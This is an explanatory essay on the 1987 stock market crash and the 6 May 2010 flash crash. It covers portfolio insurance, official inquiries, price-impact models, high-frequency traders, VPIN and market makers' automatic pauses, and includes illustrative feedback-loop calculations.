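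The Task Force gave the insurers the largest role. It thought that their selling, and the prospect of more, drew in other sellers, whose sales lowered prices and triggered the insurers again. Its best evidence is that the heaviest selling coincided closely with the sharpest falls and came from few institutions. The top ten sellers of futures on Monday accounted for about half of all volume outside the market makers. However, the insurers' rule made them sell after falls, so we would expect them to sell heavily while prices dropped even if their sales had no effect on prices.

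The SEC's staff was more cautious, concluding that index futures and the strategies built on them were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines" but not the "sole cause" of the crash. The staff reasoned that share prices now often moved first in the futures market, and that futures strategies made share trading faster and more concentrated and exposed specialists to larger risks. According to Carlson, the staff also thought that other investors became less willing to buy because they could not tell how much the insurers had left to sell.

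The CFTC's final report found no empirical support for the cascade theory, in which hedging in futures and index arbitrage interacted to produce a downward spiral. It drew attention instead to a single mutual fund group that sold nearly 17.5 million shares in Monday's first half hour, about a quarter of the New York exchange's volume in that period, although it singled out the portfolio insurers' programs too. The mutual fund sales are difficult to reconcile with any explanation that starts with futures, because the group was selling to repay its investors and used no hedging formula. But those investors may have wanted their money because prices had fallen on Friday, in which case their withdrawals were also part of a feedback loop.

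The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where S&P 500 futures traded, appointed its own committee of three finance professors and a lawyer. *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988) argued that the selling had hit the stock and futures markets at the same time, and that futures only seemed to lead on Monday morning because many shares had not opened. A study by the economist Lawrence Harris, who corrected the index for the stale prices of unopened shares, supported the committee on this point. The committee also calculated that traders in Chicago had absorbed selling that arbitrageurs did not pass on to New York, equal to 85 million shares, or about 14% of the New York exchange's volume.

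This explanation is convincing for the opening but less so for the rest of the day. Most shares were trading by 11:00, and the afternoon gaps were too large and lasted too long for stale prices to explain fully. The committee itself agreed with the Task Force that the markets were most chaotic when the arbitrage link was broken.

Miller and colleagues also asked the exchange's staff to test whether price changes in each 15-minute interval on 19 and 20 October were related to trading by pension funds and by broker-dealers. The staff found no reliable relationship. This is some evidence against a simple cascade, in which more insurance selling in an interval should go with a larger fall. But the two days contain only about 52 intervals, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. The test also relies on variation in selling, so it could miss the effect of steady selling that lowered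 prices all day. And if other traders sold ahead of the insurers, prices would have moved before the insurers' own trades.

The SEC's staff reported that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage made up no more than 20% of volume in S&P 500 shares over all of Monday, but more than 60% in three ten-minute intervals between 1:00 and 2:00 p.m. The committee (Miller and colleagues) made the good objection that choosing short enough intervals can make almost any seller's share of volume approach 100%.

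### Other countries and other explanations

Share prices fell steeply in many countries with little or no portfolio insurance, and the US market fell less than other countries' markets. The economist Richard Roll compared 22 national markets and found that October 1987 was the only month since 1981 in which all of them fell. According to Fortune's summary, Roll attributed the start of the US crash and much of its depth to each market's normal response to a worldwide movement. He found no significant relationship between how far a country's market fell and whether it had index futures or options, margin rules or price limits.

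Roll's comparison shows that a market could crash without portfolio insurers of its own, but not that US insurers were unimportant, because a fall in New York could have frightened investors elsewhere. The timing gives this some support. Tokyo fell only 2.5% before New York opened on Monday, then almost 15% overnight after New York had crashed. London's fall on Monday morning may be better evidence of a cause outside the US, although traders there were partly catching up with Friday's losses in New York because a storm had closed the London market that day. Fortune mainly objects that Roll never explains why expectations would have changed so much worldwide at once.

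The triggers, by contrast, are specific but seem too small. Fortune calculates that the rise in bond yields from Tuesday to Friday justified a fall in share prices of about 6.4%, but prices had already fallen about 10% before Monday's crash. The takeover bill is a more doubtful trigger. Mitchell and Netter studied five announcements about it and found that the S&P 500 moved in the predicted direction each time, but Fortune thought it unlikely that a bill affecting a limited group of companies could move the whole market so much. He also cites Seyhun's finding that company insiders bought unusually heavily in October 1987, which suggests that they saw nothing in their own businesses to justify the fall. But they would have had no special knowledge of interest rates, and the data were monthly, so they may have bought after the crash because shares had become cheap.

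Shiller looked for a psychological cause. His questionnaire, which 605 individuals and 284 institutions answered, listed recent news stories and left space for others. No individuals and only three institutions wrote in the takeover bill. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. Shiller argues that years of rising prices and much talk of debt and overvaluation had prepared people to expect a crash. In his account, when prices fell sharply in the week of 14 October, many of them decided it had begun. Carlson reports that many respondents said they had reacted more to the price falls than to any particular news.

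This is also positive feedback, but it runs through people's expectations instead of a formula. It may well have been the larger loop, since insurers made only about 15% of sales. But the survey counted people rather than money, so a few speculators in takeover shares could have started the selling on Wednesday without showing up in it. People are also not very reliable at explaining why they sold. Shiller's two loops would also have reinforced each other, because someone who sold from fear on Monday afternoon was often reacting to a price that insurers had just pushed down.

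### Was the insurers' selling too small to matter?

Leland and Rubinstein, whose firm sold portfolio insurance, published a defence of it in 1988. They doubted that the insurers' sales on 19 October, which came to only 0.2% of the value of all US shares, could have lowered prices by 20%. For that to happen, the elasticity of demand for shares would have to be 0.2/20 = 0.01, meaning that a 1% fall in price attracts buyers for only 0.01% of all shares. Many studies of individual companies' shares had found an elasticity of 1 or more. In a theoretical model that Brennan and Schwartz published in 1989, the insurers' sales likewise had only about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

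This argument persuaded many economists, but its weak point is that it compares the $6 billion with all US shares, worth $3 trillion. Most shareholders were not ready to buy more on Monday afternoon, and many couldn't have done so quickly even if they had wanted to. Over a few hours, the relevant comparison is with the money ready to buy, and $6 billion was large compared with the specialists' $3 billion.

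### Gennotte and Leland: mistaking hedging for bad news

In 1990 Leland and Gerard Gennotte published a different answer in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. In their model, a small amount of selling can cause a large fall in prices even if every investor behaves rationally.

Some investors in the model have information about what shares are worth. Others, such as market makers, know something about why people are selling. Most have neither and learn only from the price. These uninformed investors know that prices usually fall because somebody has bad news, so they respond to a fall by lowering their estimate of what shares are worth. This is sensible on average, but if the sellers are following a hedging rule, there is no bad news, and the uninformed investors refuse to buy at prices they would otherwise think cheap.

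A simplified version with mostly invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that for each 1% by which the price is below their estimate of its value, investors buy $10 billion of shares. If they know that the selling is only hedging, their estimate stays where it was, and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1%. Now suppose they attribute a fraction a of any fall to bad news. A 1% fall then opens a gap of only (1 − a)% between the price and their estimate, so the price must fall further to attract the same buyers:

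k = 0.1 / (1 − a)

The insurers' rules called for about $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall, so h = 1.2. If an outside shock first lowers prices by 2%, the results are:

| Share of a fall that investors attribute to bad news (a) | Fall per $1 billion sold (k) | Loop gain (h × k) | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.12 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 1.2 | Does not settle nearby |

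The insurers sell by the same rule in every row, and only the other investors' beliefs about the selling change. In the last row, the price drops until something outside this simple version of the model stops it. In Gennotte and Leland's full model, the price falls suddenly to a much lower level, at which better-informed investors are willing to buy enough to absorb the selling. It takes far more hedging to cause a crash when everyone knows about the hedging in advance.

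The objection about size does not hold in this model, because elasticities measured in normal times would not apply when investors misread the reason for the selling. The model also fits the SEC staff's observation that investors could not tell how much the insurers had left to sell. Miller and colleagues, who otherwise defended the futures market, wrote that if fear of the insurers' future sales had made things worse, the remedy was faster information about those sales.

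The model doesn't show how far investors were misled in 1987, because nobody measured a. The insurers' strategy was public knowledge before the crash, and some large traders tried to profit by predicting its trades. The model explains the crash only if enough other buyers failed to recognise the insurers' selling, or at least its scale, on the day. That is plausible, given how late and unreliable the exchange's information was by Monday afternoon.

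### Estimating the price impact

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) tried to estimate how much the insurers' sales should have moved prices. They started with more than 400,000 orders in individual US shares from 2001–05, placed when institutions moved their money from one manager to another. These orders are useful because the institutions weren't trading on news about the companies. Kyle and Obizhaeva then scaled the results up to the whole market.

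The scaling is the controversial step. The usual assumption is that selling 5% of a day's volume has about the same effect in any market, or a smaller one in a very active market. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that markets run at different speeds. In a share near the bottom of the S&P 500, a new decision to trade might arrive every four minutes, while in the market as a whole one arrives about every second. By their estimate, a day of trading in the whole market corresponds to about 225 days in that share. A sale of 5% of one day's volume is then like selling 5% of the share's volume every day for 225 days. Their formula is

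fall = 0.0005 × (D / D*)^(1/3) × (σ / σ*)^(4/3) × Q / (0.01V)

Q is the quantity sold, V is a normal day's volume, D is the value of a normal day's trading, and σ is the daily volatility. The starred quantities are the values of D and σ for a benchmark share, $40 million and 2%. Selling a quarter of a day's volume of the benchmark share lowers its price by 1.25%. In their example of the modern US market, D is 6,750 times as large and σ is half as large, so selling the same fraction of a day's volume lowers prices 7.5 times as much, or by about 9.4%.

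They applied the formula to five episodes for which the size of the sales is known:

| Episode | Sales as a share of a normal day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | 265% | 46.4% | 25% |
| 1987 crash | 67% | 16.8% | 32% |
| One seller's futures orders, three days after the 1987 crash | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales of a rogue trader's positions, 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
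| 2010 flash crash | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

The usual assumption about elasticity predicts a fall of 0.63% for 1987. If Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula is even roughly right, the insurers' sales were large enough to account for about half of the crash. In the simple model of a feedback loop, this would mean a loop gain of about 0.5 for the insurers alone. News, mutual funds, frightened investors and the breakdown of arbitrage would account for the other half of the crash.

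This number is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The formula was fitted to fairly small orders in single shares, and Kyle and Obizhaeva applied it to sales thousands of times larger, in other decades. They assumed that impact grows in proportion to the size of the sale. Many studies of institutional orders find that it grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the size, and Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that crashes are especially hard to explain on that assumption. The formula also predicts a fall in 1929 almost twice as large as the actual one. Kyle had worked on the Task Force's staff, although his argument should be judged on the data. The safest conclusion is that the insurers' sales may have been big enough to do great damage, and that Leland and Rubinstein's objection, which compares those sales with the value of all shares, is not enough to rule this out.

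For 2010, by contrast, the formula predicts that the large sale of E-mini contracts would lower prices by only 0.61%, about an eighth of the 5.12% fall that occurred. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the seller traded unusually fast, which exaggerated the effect for a few minutes. Prices fell much further than predicted in both of the very rapid episodes in their table, which fits this explanation, but the formula has no term for speed, so it can't be used to test the idea. Since the size of the sale accounts for so little of the fall, other traders' responses must have mattered a good deal.

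### Why prices did not bounce back

If forced selling caused half of the 1987 crash, we might expect prices to have recovered that half once the selling stopped, as they did within minutes in 2010. Some of the fall did reverse. The futures lost about 17% in the last two hours of Monday and regained all of it early on Tuesday, before falling again. The Dow closed at 1,738 on Monday and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 over the following days, regaining roughly a fifth to a third of its loss since 13 October. The part that reversed is the easiest to blame on a temporary shortage of buyers.

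The slow recovery is more difficult to explain. One reason is that the selling hadn't stopped. On Tuesday portfolio insurers still made about 40% of public sales in the futures market, and under their models they should have sold much more. The seller in 2010 had a fixed number of contracts to sell and stopped when they were sold. Gennotte and Leland's model suggests another reason, that investors who thought bad news had caused the fall had no way of finding out that they were wrong. After the five-minute plunge in 2010, investors could see quite quickly that nothing had happened to the companies, but this was much less clear in 1987, after four days of losses, with interest rates up and banks under strain.

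The crash may also have permanently removed a source of demand for shares. Pension funds had bought more shares because they believed portfolio insurance would let them sell in time. After 19 October they knew it might not, and Miller and colleagues reported that the money under such programmes fell steadily over the following months. Those funds had good reason to hold fewer shares than before, even at lower prices. If they did, portfolio insurance also caused part of the lasting fall, because it had encouraged the earlier buying. But the data would look the same if prices had simply risen too far and then corrected, and Miller and colleagues thought insured funds had contributed less than 5% of that year's rise.

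## How a sell program and fast traders interacted in the futures market on 6 May 2010

The large sale at the centre of the 2010 crash began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time, when a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned against a further fall in prices. No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. The CFTC and SEC staff did not name the group in their joint report, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas.

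The group used a program set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale would finish. Only two one-day sales of E-minis in the previous 12 months had been as large, and the same group had made one of them. For that earlier sale, its staff entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

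A target of 9% of trading volume would have been cautious on an ordinary day. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken nearly two and a half hours. It finished much sooner because trading volume rose sharply, probably in part because of the program's own selling.

### From 2:32 to 2:45:28 p.m.

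The E-mini stood at 1,127.75 when the program started. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs trade often and very fast and keep small positions. Others were slower market makers and investors who wanted to hold the contracts for longer. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. Their trades carried some of the selling into the share market, as index arbitrage had done in 1987.

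High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold. They did not want to keep these contracts, and from 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000. They were now competing for the remaining buyers with the sell program they had been buying from a few minutes earlier. According to the CFTC and SEC, the E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

The HFTs then began to trade mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. In their 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues called this a "hot potato" effect, because the firms were passing the same contracts around while few outsiders were willing or able to take them. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds. The figures imply that about 55,000 contracts changed hands in total, roughly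 40 times the usual pace. Volume was a poor guide to liquidity, however, because by 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders added up to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

In the last second, a series of trades took the price from 1,062 to 1,056. The next trade would have been another 6.5 points lower, so the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Prices started to climb soon afterwards, and by 3:06 the E-mini was back at 1,123.75.

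By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering.

### How volume could raise the program's own selling

The program ignored prices, but it sent more sell orders when trading volume rose, CNNMoney (2010) reported from the official findings. Suppose a high-frequency trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to a second, which sells it to a third. The exchange records three trades, although no long-term investor has taken the contract. The program counts all three as volume and sends more sell orders in response.

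In a simple model of this loop, each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of recorded volume in the next minute, including the sale itself and any resales. The program responds by selling 9% of that volume, or 0.09m contracts. If m is 5, each contract sold leads to 0.45 of a contract in further sales, and the extra selling dies away. If m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, each round of extra selling is larger than the one before.

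Now add 6,000 contracts a minute of unrelated trading, close to the average for the previous three days:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (6,000 + m × this minute's sales)

Starting from 540 contracts in the first minute, the program would take the following times to sell 75,000:

| Volume per contract sold (m) | Multiplier (0.09m) | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | About 127 minutes |
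| 5 | 0.45 | About 77 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | About 22 minutes |
| 15 | 1.35 | Just under 10 minutes |

The table is only an illustration, because estimating m would require knowing how much trading would have happened without the program. That is hard to know because news from Greece and falling prices were also raising volume. The table does show that the loop could speed up the selling without being explosive. With m at 10, the extra selling eventually dies away, but the order finishes in 22 minutes instead of two hours.

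For m to exceed 11, a contract would have to change hands about every five and a half seconds. It is unclear how often contracts moved that fast before the last half minute. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated in 2011 that HFTs as a group normally took 137 seconds to halve their net position, which seems too slow for m to exceed 11. But the group's net position can shrink slowly even while its members quickly trade the same contracts among themselves. In the hot-potato seconds, HFTs traded about 1,900 contracts a second, compared with about 34 a second on the previous days.

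Several things would have limited the loop. HFTs can resell only if somebody will buy, and a halt in trading cuts the volume that the program responds to. The program also based its selling on the previous minute's volume, so it lagged when volume was accelerating. If volume doubles every minute, 9% of the last minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. CME Group said in its defence that the program made less than 5% of all sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. The lag may explain how the share could be this low even if the program followed its rule.

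The loop could change only the speed of the sale, because the order was fixed at 75,000 contracts. But speed can matter a great deal, since buyers need time to notice a low price, decide it is a bargain and find the money. Kyle and Obizhaeva gave the speed of the sale as a possible reason prices fell much further than their formula predicted.

### Who traded, and how much they would hold

The best evidence on who bought and sold comes from *The Flash Crash*, which Kirilenko and colleagues published in 2017. They studied more than 15,000 accounts over 3–6 May, using the exchange's audit trail, a confidential record of every completed trade that identifies the accounts on both sides and shows which one initiated it. Their work doesn't independently confirm the official report, because the CFTC and SEC staff drew on an early version of the paper and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as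 employees or contractors.

E-mini traders had no official labels such as "market maker", so "The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" classifies accounts by how they traded. An account counted as a short-term intermediary if it met three conditions over 3–5 May. It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days. Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the number of contracts it had traded. Its minute-by-minute position also stayed very close to that final position, typically within 0.5% of its daily volume. The paper labels the 16 intermediaries with the most trades High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts kept their labels on 6 May even if they traded differently that day, so relabelling could not hide a change in behaviour.

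They classified everyone else day by day. Fundamental Buyers and Sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume, as a pension fund or mutual fund might. Small Traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. They called the remaining accounts Opportunistic Traders, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

| Category | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
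|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

HFTs did a third of the trading but were willing to hold only small positions. The 16 HFTs' combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. Between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought. HFTs and Market Makers could not have absorbed this difference without abandoning their strategy of holding small positions. Opportunistic Traders bought most of it, perhaps because they could hedge by selling shares at the same time.

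Other traders also put pressure on prices. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that Fundamental Sellers together sold more than 80,000 contracts net during the fall, about 15 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The sell program's 35,000 contracts were less than half of that total. US authorities later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the pressure with orders he meant to cancel. However, the program's sales were about as large as the gap between what Fundamental Sellers sold and what Fundamental Buyers bought. Without the program, the two groups' trades might have roughly balanced, although fewer buyers would have come forward if prices had fallen less.

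### Whether the fast traders withdrew

A popular explanation of the crash was that fast traders, who had no duty to quote prices, simply stopped trading when the market became dangerous. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether intermediaries changed how they traded, using this regression for each second of the day:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

Here y is the group's combined inventory in contracts, Δy is the change in that inventory over one second, and Δp is the change in price, in ticks of a quarter point. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group returns to a small position, and the β coefficients measure how its buying relates to price changes over the last 20 seconds. ε is the part of Δy that the other terms don't explain.

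On 3–5 May, when the price rose by one tick, HFTs bought about 32 contracts net in the same second, while Market Makers sold about 14. When the price fell, both groups did the opposite. Market Makers therefore tended to slow price changes, as textbooks describe, whereas HFTs traded in the direction of the change and started to reverse their trades about 10 seconds later.

When the model allowed the coefficients to differ during the fall, only one of the 21 price coefficients for HFTs differed significantly from its usual value, about what we would expect by chance. Many of the coefficients for Market Makers changed. Outside the crash, Market Makers bought about 15 contracts in the same second as a one-tick fall, but during the crash they bought only about one. The coefficients for later seconds suggest that they did much of their buying some seconds afterwards, when the price had often moved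 again.

All 16 HFTs traded E-mini contracts that day, and their volume rose to about 1.46 million contracts from a daily average of about 820,000. This is good evidence against the claim that they abandoned the market as prices fell. There is stronger evidence that slower firms withdrew. According to the 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, about half of the ordinary intermediaries closed their positions and left the market once trading resumed after the pause. They had bought early in the decline, failed to sell in time and lost heavily, while the HFTs made more money than usual.

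Despite this result, HFTs may have supported the market less than they had on other days. The regression explains only about 2% of the second-by-second changes in their inventories, so a lot could have changed without affecting it. The audit trail also contains only completed trades, so a firm could have cancelled most of its waiting orders, or halved their size, and still have shown the same relationship between inventory and price.

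The 2011 draft contains a result consistent with this. Kirilenko and colleagues separated trades that HFTs initiated from trades in which somebody else accepted an HFT's waiting order. On 3–5 May, when the price fell by a tick, HFTs bought about 26 contracts net through their waiting orders. During the fall on 6 May, they instead sold about 9 through such orders. Kirilenko and colleagues attributed this to HFTs selling to Opportunistic Traders, who were buying aggressively. Whatever the reason, the HFTs' waiting orders had stopped cushioning the fall. The main text of the 2017 article omits this comparison.

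I would therefore put less weight on whether HFTs "changed their behaviour" than on what their usual behaviour was.

Fast traders bought when others needed to sell, but they held at most a few thousand contracts, and for only a minute or two. When a much larger sale arrived, these limits made them sell into a falling market.

### How fast traders could speed up a fall

HFTs also tended to sell just before the price dropped by a tick, which could have made the fall steeper. At that point, only a few buy orders remain at the old price. A trader who can tell that they are about to run out can sell to those last buyers and then offer to buy at the lower price. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, on 3–5 May HFTs initiated 34% of the volume sold to the best-priced buyers, but 55% of the last 100 contracts before the price dropped. In the first 100 contracts at the new price, their share was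 only 15%.

In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this does little harm in calm markets, where it makes an inevitable price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. But when heavy selling keeps pushing prices down, buy orders run out faster, HFTs race to reach the last of them, and volatility rises, which makes the next set of orders run out even faster. This would be a separate feedback loop, and the extra volume would also have sped up the sell program.

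The evidence that this loop mattered on 6 May is fairly weak. HFTs accounted for 39% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop that day, against 26% of such sales in general, and the habit was no more pronounced than before. Opportunistic Traders increased their share from 21% to 34%. But these figures cover the whole day and could hide a burst of racing in the worst few minutes.

### How the authors' verdict changed

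Kirilenko and colleagues described the HFTs' role more mildly over time. In December 2010, they concluded that HFTs did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility". In May 2011, they kept that conclusion and added that the firms' positions were too small for them to have caused or prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies. In 2014, they wrote that HFTs "contributed" to the crash by selling to the available buyers before slower traders could.

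In the abstract of their 2017 article, Kirilenko and colleagues say only that the HFTs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. But in the text, they report that HFTs sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause and that this "coincided with significant additional price declines". They also state that their regressions cannot show causation, because prices and inventories affect each other.

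The newer wording is more careful, but all the versions use the same four days of trades, so the change did not come from new data that cleared the HFTs. According to the 2014 draft, the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results appeared, which prevented the authors from estimating how much the HFTs' speed cost other market makers. The statements from 2011 and 2017 can both be true, because a firm can trade as it always does and still make a crash worse.

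### Did the sell program cause the fall?

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry. Nanex, a company that sells market data, was one of the most persistent critics. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex argued that the fund group's program never submitted marketable orders, which can execute immediately against a waiting buyer. If so, the program only placed offers to sell and waited for others to accept them, and somebody else's orders must have used up the bids.

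Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders. This contradicts Nanex's claim, because market orders always execute against existing buy orders. Some of the limit orders may also have executed immediately, since a sell limit order does so if its price is low enough.

Even selling through resting limit orders can lower prices. A buyer who accepts one of these offers would otherwise have bought from another seller, who may then have to accept a lower bid. The volume feedback loop would work whether the program's orders rested in the book or executed immediately, because its rule depended on total market volume.

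The program sold more contracts after the pause than before it, while prices were rising, which is a stronger reason to doubt that it alone drove the fall. Other investors were also selling heavily during the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues found that Fundamental Sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts net in the 23 minutes of recovery, even more than during the fall, but this time Fundamental Buyers bought more than 110,000. The program followed the same selling rule in both periods, but buyers were scarce only during the fall.

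This is hard to reconcile with the view that the size of the sale determined the price. The program could still have started the trouble if the first 35,000 contracts used up the demand from buyers who were ready at 2:32 and the low price then attracted new ones. The authors suggest two reasons why the new buyers took so long. Some investors may have been unable to tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news about the economy, a confusion that Gennotte and Leland had built into their model of the 1987 crash. Others may already have bought as much as they wanted as prices fell earlier in the day.

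### Was the market already in trouble?

In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for the cause of the crash in the hours before the sell program started. They argued that market makers had been facing "toxic" order flow, in which the people trading with them tend to know more than they do. Market makers who keep losing money this way eventually trade less or leave, leaving very few buyers for a large sale.

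Their measure of toxicity is the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, or VPIN. To calculate it, divide the day's trades into blocks of equal volume, and estimate how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. Then average the imbalance over the last n blocks:

VPIN = (1/n) × Σ |buying − selling| / block volume

A block of 1,000 contracts split evenly between buying and selling adds an imbalance of 0, while one with 800 contracts of selling and 200 of buying adds 0.6. Using volume instead of clock time makes VPIN update faster when trading is busy. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high VPIN readings in the hours before the crash and proposed the measure as a warning signal.

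Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked only after the crash and that it predicted short-run volatility poorly. The problem is partly that Easley and colleagues inferred buying and selling from price changes. When the price rises sharply during an interval, their method counts most of that interval's volume as buying. VPIN therefore rises whenever prices swing, and a high reading may reflect little more than recent volatility.

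In a later paper, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated VPIN from records that show almost exactly who initiated each E-mini trade, and it behaved in the opposite way to the original version. They also found that the original version did not improve forecasts of volatility once they accounted for recent volume and volatility. Easley and colleagues published a rejoinder, but the second finding is a serious objection to VPIN as a warning signal, because a useful signal has to give traders information they could not get from the price.

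Evidence other than VPIN also suggests that the market was fragile before the program began at 2:32. The CFTC and SEC staff described unusually high volatility and thinning liquidity at that time. Thin liquidity would help explain why a crash followed this program but not an earlier, similar order by the same group. But the earlier order also took more than five hours, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of market conditions from that of the sale's speed.

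### The link to the share market

Menkveld and Yueshen offered a different explanation for the shortage of buyers. They argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If so, E-mini sellers could no longer reach buyers in the share market, and each sale would have lowered the price more.

The trading records from early in the fall seem to contradict this. Arbitrageurs were buying E-minis and selling shares, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active Opportunistic Traders built up large positions during the crash, probably through such trades. Both findings could be right if arbitrage worked at first and failed in the last minutes, when the buy side of the E-mini book was almost empty. Arbitrage had also failed on the afternoon of 19 October 1987, when arbitrageurs stopped trading because their orders in New York were taking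 too long.

Even an arbitrageur who buys an E-mini in a few milliseconds is exposed to price changes until the matching sale of shares goes through. In their 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that some potential buyers of E-minis could not quickly hedge in other markets, where prices were also swinging and orders took longer to execute. They could not test this with records from the futures market alone, because a test would require data on every trader in every linked market. By 2:45 p.m., many firms that traded individual shares were also having serious problems.

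## How separate safety pauses emptied the market for individual shares

The five-second pause at 2:45:28 p.m. ended the fall in the futures market, but many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Procter & Gamble fell from just over $60 to $39.37 at about 2:47. Shortly afterwards, Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, traded at one cent. The staff of the SEC and CFTC treated this as a second liquidity crisis, which began when many of the firms that normally traded these shares stopped trading them. No news about either company could explain the prices, and neither could arbitrage with a falling futures market, because futures were already rising by then.

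### Why firms paused

Automated market-making firms build pauses into their own programs. A program may stop quoting when prices move by more than a set amount, when the firm's position or losses pass a limit, or when two sources of price data disagree. These pauses are sensible because a program that trades on faulty prices can lose a lot of money in seconds. On 6 May, the sudden fall in prices set off pauses at many firms at about the same time.

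Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Firms told the SEC and CFTC that they checked whether the extreme prices were real, how close they were to their position limits, how much they had made or lost that day, and whether their systems could handle the volume of orders. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some also feared there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Investors in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash similarly mistake falling prices for a sign of bad news.

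Firms also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which are made at prices far from any reasonable value. That evening they decided to cancel trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, but nobody knew during the crash what the cutoff would be.

In a hypothetical example, a share is worth $40 at 2:40. A market maker buys 10,000 shares at $15 and sells them a moment later at $20, for a profit of $50,000. The 60% rule cancels every trade at $16 or less, so it cancels the purchase but not the sale. The market maker now owes 10,000 shares that it doesn't have. If the price has returned to $40, buying them costs $400,000, which turns the profit into a loss of $200,000. The prospect of cancellation therefore discouraged firms from buying at very low prices, when sellers most needed buyers.

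### Ten market makers with similar limits

One firm's pause usually does little harm, because other firms are still there to trade. The trouble starts when many firms have similar limits.

Suppose that ten market makers supply equal amounts of liquidity in a share, and that a given amount of selling lowers its price by 4% when all ten are present. If the fall is inversely proportional to the number of market makers left, n, then

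fall = 40/n per cent

If one firm stops trading because its computer has broken, the fall grows from 4% to 4.4%. The other nine keep trading if their limits are, say, 10%.

Now suppose that the first firm pauses at a fall of 4.0%, the second at 4.3%, the third at 4.6%, and so on in steps of 0.3 percentage points. The first firm's exit deepens the fall to 4.4%, past the second firm's limit. The second firm's exit deepens it to 5.0%, past the limits of the third and fourth.

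| Market makers left | Fall in price | Next firm's limit (steps of 0.3 points) | Next firm's limit (steps of 1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.0% (no further exits) |
| 8 | 5.0% | 4.6% | |
| 5 | 8.0% | 5.5% | |
| 2 | 20.0% | 6.4% | |
| 1 | 40.0% | 6.7% | |

All ten firms leave when their limits are 0.3 points apart, but only the first leaves when the limits are a full point apart. The cautious firms have the tightest limits, so they leave first and make the fall worse for everyone else.

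The feedback in this example works by removing buyers. Nobody sells more than before, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold more as prices fell. Each exit raises k, the effect of a given sale on the price, and so raises the loop gain, h × k. A firm could easily miss this danger when testing its own pause, because the other nine would still be trading on an ordinary day.

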